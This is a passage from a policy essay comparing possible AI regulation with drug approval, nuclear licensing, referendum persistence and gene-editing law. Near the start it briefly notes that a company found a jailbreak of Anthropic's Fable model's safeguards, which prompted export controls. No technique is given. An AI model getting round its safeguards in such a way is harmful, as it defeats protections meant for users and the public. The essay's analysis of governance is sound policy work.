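| Regulated party | Any company that wants to sell a new drug | Developers that choose to take part |
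| Duties | Run trials, submit the data and wait for approval | Give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model |
| Institution | The FDA | The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count |
| Revision procedure | Congress amends the statute; the FDA amends its rules | The president can amend or revoke the order |

The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Another company had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, and told officials about it. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even if they lived in the United States. Anthropic could not easily tell those users apart from others,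 so it shut the models down for weeks.

OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 on June 26 at the government's request, and Axios reported on July 8 that officials had cleared a broad launch. In early August the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without a statute. A White House AI task force has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, Hashim and colleagues report.

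In *Check Before Launch*, written for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) concludes that Congress should make vetting mandatory. Sexton argues that Americans already expect the government to check medicines, cars and nuclear technology, and that a voluntary system lets developers withdraw. It also allows favouritism. The government did not restrict OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although its abilities were similar to Fable's. Sexton would let either CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, or licensed private auditors do the vetting. Any decision to block a model should have a time limit and be as reversible as possible.

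Sexton concedes that the FDA can take years to act and that a president could misuse a formal veto. Private auditors might be quicker, but developers would pay them, and they would have more trouble getting classified information. Sexton also considers CAISI's current budget of $15 million a year far too small for the job.

The libertarian Cato Institute opposes FDA-style approval, which it expects to lead to political favouritism and benefit companies close to the regulator. But Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, finds that the informal system has the same faults without the FDA's safeguards. The FDA must give technical reasons tied to specific risks, and companies can challenge them. Under the informal system, nobody outside the government knew why it considered Fable too dangerous in June but safe enough a few weeks later. Londoño therefore wants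 a statute too, limited to significant risks and with clear checks on officials.

Out of Control rejects approval more completely. It argues that start-ups and universities often can't afford the lawyers and delays that large companies can. It also argues that requiring permission to release a model may violate the First Amendment, because models produce text. The newsletter would accept voluntary testing and early access for people who defend computer networks. Its objection about start-ups is weaker against a rule limited to the few companies that can train a frontier model, but such a rule would miss a smaller company that made an existing model more dangerous.

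### Ten months or thirty days

Out of Control also argues that drug-style review is too slow for models that "come and go in just 10-15 months". Suppose something better replaces a model 12 months after it is ready. A ten-month review would take up 83 percent of that time and leave two months for sales. A 30-day review would take up 8 percent, which is close to the share for drugs. If a drug has about 12 years between its application and the arrival of cheap copies, the FDA's ten-month review takes up 7 percent of that time.

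The 83 percent figure assumes that only the first model has to wait. If its replacement also spends ten months in review, the first model stays on sale for a full year, from month 10 to month 22. The developer then loses much less than that figure suggests, though the public gets every model ten months late. The larger loss comes from competitors outside the review system. A foreign developer six months behind would skip the ten-month review and reach customers four months earlier.

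A short review is practical only if testers can learn enough before it ends. They can run thousands of copies of a model at once, so 30 days may be plenty of time to find out whether it can break into a given network. But they cannot speed up harms that develop in people over months of use, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Those would have to be detected by monitoring after release, the stage at which the FDA has been weakest.

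### How far the template travelled

Within medicine, the history mostly supports the view that early frameworks bind later law. The 1938 act is still in force under the same agency, and nearly all medical AI now goes through a shortcut that Congress wrote for the devices of 1976. The framework has changed, but slowly. Congress passed a proper device law 38 years after the 1938 act, and the statute on planned software changes 46 years after that. The duties the law imposes have changed more than the test for when it applies, which still depends on what a product is for and so leaves general chatbots largely outside its scope.

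European drug regulators long accepted weaker trials and thinner applications than the FDA did. They then moved towards the American system, and Carpenter and Ezell report that many observers now consider them stricter than the FDA. Different starting points led to similar rules, as the opposing view predicts, though thalidomide pushed both sides in the same direction. Device law converged less. Since the 1990s European countries have relied on private bodies to certify most higher-risk devices, and a 2017 reform kept those bodies but tightened their supervision.

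The comparison with drugs has so far had little legal effect on frontier models, because no statute gave the FDA or anyone else the power to approve them. When officials wanted to stop a model in June, they used export law, which already had an agency and penalties. They also adopted that law's distinction between users by nationality, which had little to do with the danger, since an American could use the same jailbreak.

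## Nuclear licensing and the cost of replacing a framework

Officials could use export law against an AI model in June 2026 because the statute already gave them the power. American nuclear regulators have also had a statute since the 1950s, but by the 2010s many companies wanted to build reactors that did not fit the detailed regulations written under it. Congress ordered new regulations in 2019, and the regulator finished them in 2026. The case gives some idea of what it takes to replace a regulatory framework after the technology has changed.

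### From monopoly to licence

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made nuclear energy a government monopoly. A civilian Atomic Energy Commission owned all fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, and companies could work on reactors only as its contractors. This system lasted eight years. The United States had less reason for secrecy after the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and American companies wanted to sell reactors and electricity. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let them build and own reactors under licence. The commission both issued the licences and promoted the industry until 1974, when Congress gave the regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

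The 1954 act requires a licence for any "utilization facility", roughly any equipment that uses fissile material in amounts that matter for defence or public safety, regardless of how it is cooled. The commission licensed early reactors cooled by sodium and by helium. But the Navy had chosen water cooling for its submarines, and utilities mostly bought larger water-cooled reactors. When the commission adopted general design criteria in 1971, it wrote them for water-cooled plants like those it had already approved.

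Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) explains that an applicant could take one of two routes, both largely tailored to big water-cooled plants. Under Part 50 of the regulations, a company gets a permit to build and later applies for a licence to operate. It can start work before the design is complete, but it may spend billions on a plant that never runs. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion and never went into commercial operation, because state and county officials refused to take part in evacuation plans.

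The NRC added Part 52 in 1989 to reduce that risk. Under Part 52, the NRC can certify a standard design once, for any number of plants, and then give a company a combined licence to build and operate a plant. Before the company loads fuel, the NRC checks that the company has built what it promised.

### Twelve reactors in one pool

NuScale Power, an Oregon company, applied at the end of 2016 to have a small reactor certified under Part 52. Up to 12 of its reactors, each producing 50 megawatts of electricity, would sit in a shared underground pool of water. Because they are water-cooled, they are much closer to the plants the regulators knew than sodium or molten-salt reactors are. Even so, several requirements did not fit the design, as NRC's *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification* (2023) explains.

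| What Part 50 required | What NuScale proposed | What the NRC did |
|---|---|---|
| A licensed operator at the controls of each fuelled reactor | Six operators for up to 12 reactors, all in one control room | Wrote a separate staffing table for the design |
| Reliable electric power for safety functions | Cooling by natural circulation, with no safety function that needs electricity | Granted an exemption |
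| A containment designed for leak tests of the whole structure | A steel vessel that inspectors can examine inside and out | Granted an exemption |
| Controls that reliably keep the reactor shut down, even with one control rod stuck | A reactor that could restart in some conditions, at less than 10 percent of full power | Granted an exemption after checking that the core would stay cool |

The NRC granted NuScale 17 exemptions from Part 50. Some were needed only because the regulations required a particular method, such as backup power, and NuScale had found another way to keep the core cool. The control-rod exemption is harder to attribute to outdated wording, since any regulator would want to know why a reactor might restart after an accident.

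The review also found problems unrelated to the age of the rules. NuScale first wrote that a device in its steam generators would prevent a certain kind of unstable flow, but later wrote only that the device would make it less likely. The NRC was not convinced that the generators' tubes would survive. It certified the design but left the question open, so anyone who wants to build the plant has to resolve it.

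The NRC finished its safety review in August 2020, within its 42-month schedule. But a certified design is a federal regulation, so the NRC then had to propose a rule and take public comments, and the certification took effect only in February 2023. This delay of two and a half years after the technical work ended is a small example of ossification.

NuScale Power said it spent more than $500 million and 2 million hours of work preparing the application, which ran to over 12,000 pages. NEI (2018), the industry's trade association, reported that NuScale expected to pay the regulator $55 million to $65 million for the review, on top of $12 million in earlier fees. Together, these fees are about a seventh of $500 million. Much of the $500 million paid for engineering and tests that a careful company would have needed anyway, and the published total does not separate that work from the cost of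 ill-fitting rules.

NuScale blamed the NRC's limited experience with new kinds of reactor, according to Reuters Events' *NuScale outlines ‘challenges’ faced in meeting NRC regulations on SMR design*. The NRC's own account, *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff’s Review* (2022), finds fault on both sides. NuScale applied before it had finished designing its pipes, and tests of a new valve led to redesigns during the review. It asked for 60 days to answer each of the NRC's questions, twice what the NRC had proposed, and still missed that deadline about 30 percent of the time. The NRC split the work among specialists who did not always know how much their topic mattered to the plant's overall risk. Its usual way of reviewing electric power made little sense for NuScale until other chapters had shown that the plant was safe without power.

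The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power, argues in *Lessons from NuScale's Design Certification Process* that if a smaller version of a familiar reactor took this much effort, less familiar designs will fit the old framework even worse. This is plausible, but experience also helped. NuScale applied for approval of a more powerful version of its reactor at the end of 2022, and the NRC approved it under the same rules in May 2025, two months ahead of schedule.

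### Permission to build and reasons to build

Licensing rules do not seem to fully explain the long American pause in building reactors, because companies did not finish most of the reactors they had permission to build. By 2022 the NRC had completed its reviews of combined licences for 14 new reactors. Companies began to build four, and only two have reached commercial operation, according to American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule Overview and Implications* (2026). Those two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, cost about $35 billion, more than double the original estimate, and came into service seven years late. The owners of the other two, in South Carolina, abandoned them in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. Companies lost interest in the remaining ten as shale gas became cheap and demand for electricity stopped growing.

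Something similar had happened before. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered in the second half of the 1970s, as demand grew more slowly than they had forecast and borrowing became expensive. They cancelled many of these reactors before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led to stricter safety rules.

Critics of the NRC can fairly reply that regulation affects construction costs too, because a requirement introduced halfway through a project can force builders to redo finished work while interest accumulates. They can also point out that all 14 licensed reactors were large and water-cooled, the kind the rules suited best. A company that gave up on a molten-salt reactor because an application looked too expensive would not appear in these figures.

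NuScale's first customer, a group of utilities in the western United States, planned to build six of its reactors in Idaho but cancelled the project in November 2023 because of the price. The estimated cost had risen from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion, an increase eight times what NuScale had spent on its application. Canary Media's *A small modular nuclear reactor just got US approval* had already cited rising cost targets as a reason for caution. IEER (2023), a research institute critical of the design, saw rising costs and serious safety concerns as the two constants in NuScale's history.

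The old rules evidently made a new design slower and more expensive to approve, but they probably explain much less of the shortage of new reactors than construction costs and weak demand do. The NRC's estimate of what its new licensing rule will save supports this. PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors* puts the estimated net savings at $152 million to $203 million, less than half of what NuScale spent on one application.

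### Seven years for an optional rule

In January 2019 Congress told the NRC to write licensing rules that would suit any reactor technology, and gave it until the end of 2027. An early full draft ran to about 1,200 pages, and developers complained that it would be more burdensome than the existing rules. The commissioners ordered changes in 2024. The resulting rule, Part 53, took effect on April 29, 2026, more than seven years after the law but more than a year ahead of the deadline cited in Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). *NRC approves new regulatory pathway for next-generation reactors* (Marshall and Camacho, 2026) calls it the first rewrite of the licensing rules in three decades.

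Part 53 sets out what a plant's safety features have to achieve and lets the applicant choose the means. The applicant then proves that the features work, using some combination of analysis, tests, prototypes and operating experience. A reactor that stays cool without electricity should no longer need an exemption from a rule about backup power.

Part 53 is optional, however, so a company can still use the older Part 50 or Part 52 (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors*, 2026). Part 53 also takes some of its content from them. For example, the NRC says that Part 53's requirement to prove that safety features work "closely aligns" with the language of Part 50.

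President Trump wanted a faster and much broader change. In an executive order of May 23, 2025, he told the NRC to complete a "wholesale revision" of its regulations within 18 months, by late November 2026. The order also set a separate 18-month limit for deciding on a new reactor. By early December 2026 the NRC had finished only some of the revision.

| Rule | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
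| Part 53, which Congress ordered in 2019 | In force since April 29 |
| Use of safety evidence from military and Energy Department test reactors | Final version announced on October 22 |
| Faster hearings when opponents challenge a licence | Final version announced on October 30 |
| Fewer reviews by the NRC's independent safety committee | Final version announced on November 12 |
| Separate licensing rules for very small reactors (Part 57) | Proposed on May 1 |
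| A 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing | Proposed by early July |

The October 22 rule was the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC finalised under the order, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). By then 17 of the 18 months had passed. The unfinished parts included a 553-page proposal, which *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes as possibly the most consequential in a generation. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, had said in September that the work would continue "well into next year" (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*). The old rules could not be replaced on time, even though the president wanted them gone and the agency was willing to cooperate.

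Companies developing fusion power avoided Part 50 more easily. In 2023, before anyone had built a commercial fusion plant, they persuaded the NRC to regulate their machines more like particle accelerators than like reactors. Congress confirmed this approach in 2024.

The nuclear licensing system of 1954 supports the binding view, but the monopoly of 1946 is better evidence for the opposing view. Few private businesses depended on the monopoly when Congress ended it. By 2019 the licensing system had more than 60 years of precedent, and nearly a hundred working reactors held licences under it. Congress therefore added a new route and left the old ones in place, much as it had added to the steamboat and device laws. If AI law is similar, a first framework will be easiest to replace early, before much depends on it.

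### Lessons that do not need a close match

Researchers have looked to nuclear history for advice on AI more often than to most other fields. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that do so. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for studies in English that focused on AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear case. The review left out works that discussed the analogy without examining any nuclear history or theory, and works that would simply extend existing treaties to AI weapons. It sorted the rest into four problem areas:

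- The early development of a powerful technology. Toby Ord, for example, studied Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. Ord concluded that AI developers cannot rely on secrecy to give them time for safety work at the last moment.
- International security. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the theory of nuclear deterrence, proposing that the threat of attacks on AI infrastructure could discourage any one state from racing to superintelligence.
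- International institutions and agreements, including proposals for inspections and limits on military AI.
- Domestic safety regulation. One proposal would make developers show that certain risks stay below set limits, as nuclear operators have to.

Hatz's central finding is that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even where the two differ. The comparison supplies concepts such as deterrence, points to policies that failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activity under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. An AI treaty that froze one country's advantage might fail for the same reason, whether or not software resembles uranium.

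The finding is persuasive for research, but the selection of works favours it, because people who think the analogy is useless seldom write studies drawing lessons from it. Lawmakers also need a closer match than researchers do, because an analogy written into a statute creates legal duties.

Nuclear liability law shows how long a temporary measure can last. One work in the review examines it as a model for liability when an AI disaster costs more than any developer could pay. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor owners buy private insurance and, after a serious accident, all contribute to a shared fund. The act also caps what they owe. Congress intended it to help a young industry for ten years but has renewed it repeatedly, most recently in 2024, and it now runs until 2065.

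### An NRC for AI

In June 2026 Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for an independent federal agency for AI, similar to the NRC. In an interview with the Bucks County Beacon, he also cited the electricity and aviation regulators, and asked for safety standards and an agency stronger than the Commerce Department's existing AI body.

Opponents argue that such an agency would stifle AI as, they say, the NRC stifled nuclear power. The reactor evidence only partly supports this, because most companies that received combined licences chose not to build. But delay matters more in AI. The NRC took 42 months to review NuScale's design. A review of that length that began when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 would have lasted until May 2026. Even the new 18-month target for reactors is longer than many models stay in use. Approval modelled on drug regulation would have the same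 problem.

Khanna's agency could set goals and let developers choose how to meet them, as Part 53 does, instead of copying Part 50. It would then need a way to measure whether developers had met the goals, which AI testers still lack for loss of control. Nuclear regulators were also slow to get one. The first large American study of the probability of reactor core damage appeared in 1975, and the NRC did not adopt a general policy on using such estimates until 1995. An AI agency might therefore have to start with detailed rules about today's models, similar to the reactor rules that caused problems for NuScale.

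The NRC's recent history is also a warning about independence, the quality that Khanna's proposal emphasises. President Trump dismissed one of its commissioners in June 2025. AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence* argues that the executive orders of 2025 weakened the agency by giving the White House budget office oversight of its rules and imposing shorter licensing timelines. Murphy reports that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nuclear security think tank, reached a similar conclusion. He also reports that Nieh rejected it, saying that the NRC, like other agencies, follows the administration's general policies but makes its own regulatory decisions. Whether or not Nieh is right, an AI agency on the same model would be open to the same pressure, probably from a president with an even stronger interest in the technology.

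### An IAEA for AI

The heads of OpenAI suggested in 2023 that superintelligence might eventually need a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. Supporters hope that an AI counterpart could set standards, conduct research and verify agreements. Hatz finds that most studies of the idea also stress its limits. Software is harder to monitor than uranium, private companies lead AI development, and governments do not agree about the danger as they did after Hiroshima. Many of the studies favor dividing the work among several bodies.

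The idea was still a proposal when Hatz completed the review in August 2025. That month the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular intergovernmental dialogue, but gave neither the power to inspect.

The IAEA began with much weaker powers than its admirers now have in mind. It opened in 1957, partly to spread peaceful nuclear technology. Most countries accepted inspections of all their nuclear material only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. After the discovery in 1991 that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from inspectors, the agency sought wider access to undeclared sites. An AI agency that developed at that pace would get its most important powers three or four decades after its founding.

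### What a licence would cover

Nuclear regulators can license and count a physical substance. The nearest equivalents in AI are the chips used to train and run models and the models' weights, which are the numbers set during training.

| | Fissile material | Advanced AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| How someone gets more | Enriches uranium or makes plutonium in a reactor | Buys them from a few manufacturers | Copies a file |
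| How an inspector finds it | Measures radiation and checks records | Looks for large data centres and checks sales records | Has to search computers, and a copy may be anywhere |
| Ordinary uses | Mostly power, research and medicine | Most kinds of computing, including science and games | Anything the model can do |
| What happens after a theft | The owner's stock is short | The owner's stock is short | The owner still has the original |

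Chips are the better match, and several of the works Hatz reviewed propose controlling them roughly as treaties control uranium. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, and a data centre with 100,000 of them is hard to hide. Mauricio Baker, whose study is among the 43, thinks that checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as it is for nuclear treaties if governments focus on hardware and prepare the methods early.

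The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that figure is fairly stable because it depends on physics. The computation needed to train an AI model with a given ability, however, keeps falling as training methods improve. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today and the requirement halves every year. It would take about 3,100 chips after five years and about 100 after ten. A licence that applied only to the largest data centres would then miss most of the places where someone could train such a model, while one that applied to anyone with 100 chips or more would cover thousands of ordinary businesses.

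Model weights fit the comparison with nuclear material less well. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a drive the size of a phone. Nuclear inspectors check for missing material by comparing what a plant should have with what it does have, but this method wouldn't detect a thief who copied a model, because the original would still be there.

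Model weights are more like the design of a bomb, which American law also tried to control. The 1946 act made information about the design of nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, and the 1954 act kept that rule. In 1979 the government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published much the same information. Readers of the article would still have needed plutonium and a great deal of engineering to build a bomb, whereas someone with a stolen model needs only enough chips to run it, far fewer than its developer used to train it.

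## Whether the first choice makes a lasting difference: close votes and gene editing

American law has kept nuclear weapon designs secret since 1946, but any later Congress would almost certainly have passed the same rule, so the first choice probably made little difference. Counting how many laws or agencies survive does not show whether the government would have ended up with similar ones anyway. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) found that 148 of 175 federal organisations that existed in 1923 were still operating in 1973. David Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) found that 62 percent of the agencies created since 1946 had gone by 1997. Kaufman's survival rate is higher partly because his method missed every agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973.

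### Votes that could have gone either way

Close referendums let researchers compare many measures that narrowly passed with many that narrowly failed. If a measure passes by 501,000 votes to 499,000, bad weather in one city could have changed the result. Economists make this comparison with a regression discontinuity design. They plot each measure's vote share against whether the policy is in force years later, then fit one trend line to the measures that failed and another to those that passed. The slopes of the lines account for the fact that popular measures are more likely to become law eventually, whatever the result of the vote. The jump between the lines at the threshold, usually 50 percent, is the estimated effect of passing. The method would fail if campaigners could push a vote just past the threshold at will, which is hard to do in a statewide election.

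The economist Zach Freitas-Groff, then at Stanford, used this design in 2023 to study more than 800 state policies put to referendums since 1900, all decided within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. According to the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy*, passing a referendum made the policy over 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or 100 years later.

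After 100 years, just under 80 percent of the policies that barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of those that barely failed. So out of every 100 policies that barely passed, about 80 were still law, but about 40 of those would have been law by then even if they had failed at first. The vote made the difference for the other 40, so crediting it with all 80 would overstate its effect by a factor of two.

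The gap is 100 points just after the vote, and much of the decline comes in the first few decades, when supporters of failed measures try again and often win. After that it shrinks very slowly. In the urn model of precedent, too, most of the first ruling's influence faded early and the rest lingered. Freitas-Groff estimates that passing a measure keeps it in force for at least 100 extra years on average, whereas charities that fund policy campaigns have often assumed about five. Freitas-Groff's estimate relies on extrapolation. Only votes held by the early 1920s can be followed for a full century, so the 100-year result comes from the oldest part of the data.

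### Why the losing side stops trying

Freitas-Groff attributes this to fading attention. A policy reaches the ballot when an unusual number of people care about it. Interest then returns to normal, and few people bother to repeal a policy that passed or revive one that failed. He found no evidence that voters changed their minds after a policy passed, or that policies gained support over time.

This result counts against one version of the binding view, which holds that rules last because companies, officials and customers organise themselves around them. If that were the main reason, support for a policy should grow in the years after it passes. The referendums suggest that many rules last mainly because nobody is thinking about them. Such rules are also more fragile, since a single scandal could reopen them, whereas auditors and insurers who earn their living from a rule would defend it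 even under scrutiny.

Several checks support the main result. Neither Freitas-Groff's own ratings of a policy's importance nor official forecasts of its cost predicted how strongly it persisted, which suggests that the effect isn't limited to trivial policies. Obsolete laws left on the books don't explain it either. The effect became larger when he dropped policies that had arguably become obsolete, because legislatures often repeal such laws. He found a similar pattern in smaller samples of congressional legislation, state legislation and foreign referendums.

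The effect was somewhat weaker for policies that affected many people directly or had received a lot of news coverage before the election campaign. It also seemed weaker where the two sides could bargain, as they can over a tax rate but not over whether to abolish the death penalty. Taxes and congressional bills that failed often came back later in a diluted form.

### A closely watched subject

AI law is closely watched, and it is easy to bargain over because legislators can adjust thresholds, fines and deadlines. In California, a vetoed proposal has already returned in weaker form. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, while SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

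The veto's effect depends on how broadly one defines the policy. It delayed a California law on frontier models by only a year, but the state still has no audit requirement like the one in SB 1047. Freitas-Groff counted a policy as in force if some version of it was, so he would count this veto as a short delay.

His results therefore suggest that a narrow vote on a prominent AI bill would have a smaller lasting effect than the 40 points he found for referendums, though he did not estimate one for AI. But people pay less attention to some parts of a law than to others. Newspapers report whether the government will be able to block a model, while few readers will follow how a statute counts computation when one company retrains another's model, so a definition of that kind could last as long as an ordinary referendum result. This may help explain why triggers have so often outlasted duties,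 as they did in steamboat and medical device law.

The choice of which rules to propose may matter more than the votes on them. When a referendum narrowly fails, its supporters often try again, which limits the effect of the first result, but a policy that nobody proposes has no such supporters. Freitas-Groff estimates that a successful campaign for a new policy makes it around 60 percentage points more likely to be in force later. In AI, a handful of people who draft the first bills could have a similar influence, particularly on technical questions that few others have considered.

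Referendums are still an imperfect guide, because voters answer yes or no to a finished text, while legislators amend a bill until enough of them can accept it. The study also tracks whether a policy remained in force, not whether it achieved anything. Freitas-Groff notes that policies persist so well that technology may be more likely than politics to end their impact. This leaves room for the argument that transformative AI would erase the effects of earlier rules. A technology that outgrew its legal definition tests that argument more directly.

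### Gene editing meets two older definitions

Genetic engineers in the 1980s and 1990s usually gave a plant a gene from another species, such as a bacterium. Newer tools can change a plant's own DNA at a chosen point and leave no foreign DNA behind. The best known is CRISPR, which Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna described in 2012. The European Union and the United States both had rules for the older kind of engineering, and each had to decide whether those rules covered edited plants.

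The EU's 2001 directive defines a genetically modified organism (GMO) by how it was made. An organism counts if people have altered its genetic material in a way that does not happen through mating or natural recombination. The directive exempts mutagenesis, an old method in which breeders expose seeds to radiation or chemicals and keep any useful mutants. Gene editing also produces mutations, so it was unclear whether the exemption covered it.

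A French farmers' union, the Confédération paysanne, argued that the exemption did not cover gene editing. In January 2018 the Advocate General, who advises the EU's Court of Justice, took a broader view of the exemption, but the court ruled for the union that July. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) summarises the court as holding that the directive applies to methods of mutagenesis that appeared, or mostly developed, after its adoption. Breeders could therefore sell wheat with thousands of random mutations from radiation without GMO approval, but needed approval for wheat with one deliberate deletion. The Advocate General's disagreement suggests that the case, like a close referendum, could have gone the other way.

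In 1986, the United States decided to have three agencies regulate biotechnology under existing statutes, rather than pass a special law. This policy was called the Coordinated Framework. The Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026) explains that the Department of Agriculture handles risks to plant health, the Environmental Protection Agency handles pesticides, and the FDA handles the safety of food and feed. A central principle was to regulate a product for its characteristics and risks, regardless of the process used to create it.

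In practice, whether an engineered plant was regulated in the United States also depended on how it was made. In 1987 the Agriculture Department, which had authority over plant pests under a 1957 act, began to require permission for any engineered plant made using a plant pest. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024), this rule covered most engineered plants of the time, because the main technique relied on plant-pest material. Engineers commonly carried new genes into plants with *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that causes tumours in them.

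That link between engineering and plant pests was an accident of 1980s technology. In 2011 the department told the lawn-care company Scotts that it had no authority over a bluegrass engineered to survive the weedkiller glyphosate, because Scotts had used no plant pest. For years the department had regulated a bentgrass with the same trait, and that grass had escaped from test plots in Oregon. The two grasses posed similar risks, but the department's rule covered only the bentgrass. In 2016 the department also declined to regulate a mushroom that a Pennsylvania State University scientist had edited with CRISPR to brown more slowly.

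The definitions lead to different results for very similar plants.

| Plant | US Agriculture Department, since December 2024 | EU, until July 2028 | EU, from July 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat with random mutations from radiation | No special approval | No special approval | No special approval |
| Wheat with one edited deletion and no plant-pest DNA | Usually outside the rules | GMO approval | Treated like ordinary wheat once officials verify it |
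| Wheat edited to survive a weedkiller, with no plant-pest DNA | Usually outside the rules | GMO approval | GMO approval, with some changes |
| Corn that contains a gene from a plant pest | Permit or notification, unless the department grants an exemption | GMO approval | GMO approval |

The United States regulates gene-edited animals under yet another existing template, drug law. The FDA treats a deliberate change to an animal's DNA as a new animal drug, because the legal definition of a drug includes things meant to affect the structure or function of an animal's body. In April 2025 it approved a pig edited to resist a common virus. An American breeder therefore needed something like a drug approval for an edited pig, but possibly no approval for an edited mushroom.

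### Ten years to change the European rule

In 2021 a study by the European Commission concluded that the GMO laws were "not fit for the purpose" of regulating some edited plants. One problem was enforcement, which relied on laboratories detecting the genetic change. A laboratory can generally detect a gene from another species, but it often cannot tell an edit from a natural mutation, so an inspector cannot always find out whether an importer has broken the law.

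The European Commission proposed new rules in July 2023, and Parliament and the Council adopted them on June 17, 2026. The rules will apply from July 17, 2028, almost exactly ten years after the court's ruling. Until then, gene-edited plants remain under the 2001 framework.

The new regulation creates two categories of edited plants. Category 1 covers plants that could also occur naturally or come from conventional breeding, with limits on the number and size of their genetic changes. Once officials have verified that a plant qualifies, it is exempt from the GMO laws. Category 2 plants have more complex changes and still need a risk assessment and authorisation. Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* describes this as a shift from regulating plants by how they were made to regulating them by their genetic makeup.

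The shift is incomplete, because plants edited to tolerate herbicides or to produce a known insecticide cannot enter Category 1, even if conventional breeding could have produced them. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) adds that organic farmers may not use plants from either category, and that seed bags must identify Category 1 varieties. Transgenic plants, edited animals and edited microbes stay under the old laws. The EU kept its first framework as the default and added an exception, much as American lawmakers did with nuclear licensing.

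### The American rule that came back

The US Agriculture Department spent sixteen years trying to replace its trigger for regulating engineered plants. Its plant health agency, APHIS, announced a review in January 2004. In 2008 it proposed to consider whether an engineered plant might become a harmful weed, as well as whether it posed a plant-pest risk. The proposal drew more than 88,000 comments, and APHIS withdrew it in 2015. A second proposal, in January 2017, drew only 203 comments, but APHIS withdrew it within ten months.

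The third attempt, called SECURE, became law in May 2020. It exempted some plants that conventional breeding could have produced. For others, regulators looked at the new trait and how it worked. Reviews took about 41 days on average. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, objected that most engineered and edited plants would escape any oversight.

On December 2, 2024, a federal judge in California struck the rule down because APHIS had not justified leaving weeds out. The agency had written in 2017 that looking only at plant pests would miss some risks, but in 2020 it did not explain why those risks no longer mattered. The judge cited the Supreme Court's 1983 airbag decision, which faulted an agency for the same failure. But the judge rejected the argument by farm and food safety groups that Congress required APHIS to use its powers over weeds.

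The ruling restored the older regulations, though APHIS (2024) said the decisions and permits it had already issued remained valid. Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA Seeks Input on Future Biotechnology Regulation* reports that regulation again depends largely on whether a developer used a plant pest. The groups that won the case had wanted stricter oversight, but the restored rules also leave many edited plants unregulated.

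The department asked the public for ideas in May 2026 and planned to propose a replacement in July. It missed that date, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. In November it was seeking comments on a request to exempt an engineered corn under the restored procedure (Bergeson, 2026, *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn*). The 1987 trigger was therefore in use again 39 years later, although the Trump and Biden administrations had both ordered agencies to modernise the rules.

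### What farmers grow, and why

In *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti count about ten edited plant varieties approved for sale, in the United States, Japan, Canada, China and the Philippines. None is approved in the EU, where the GMO procedure often brings the cost of developing a product to tens of millions of euros. The comparison is rough, because a country that exempts edited plants may have no approvals to count. Ten is also few given that researchers have applied the techniques in more than 1,000 studies, so regulation is probably not the only obstacle.

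The gap is much larger for older engineered crops. More than 90 percent of American corn, soybeans and cotton is genetically engineered, while European farmers grow only one engineered crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain.

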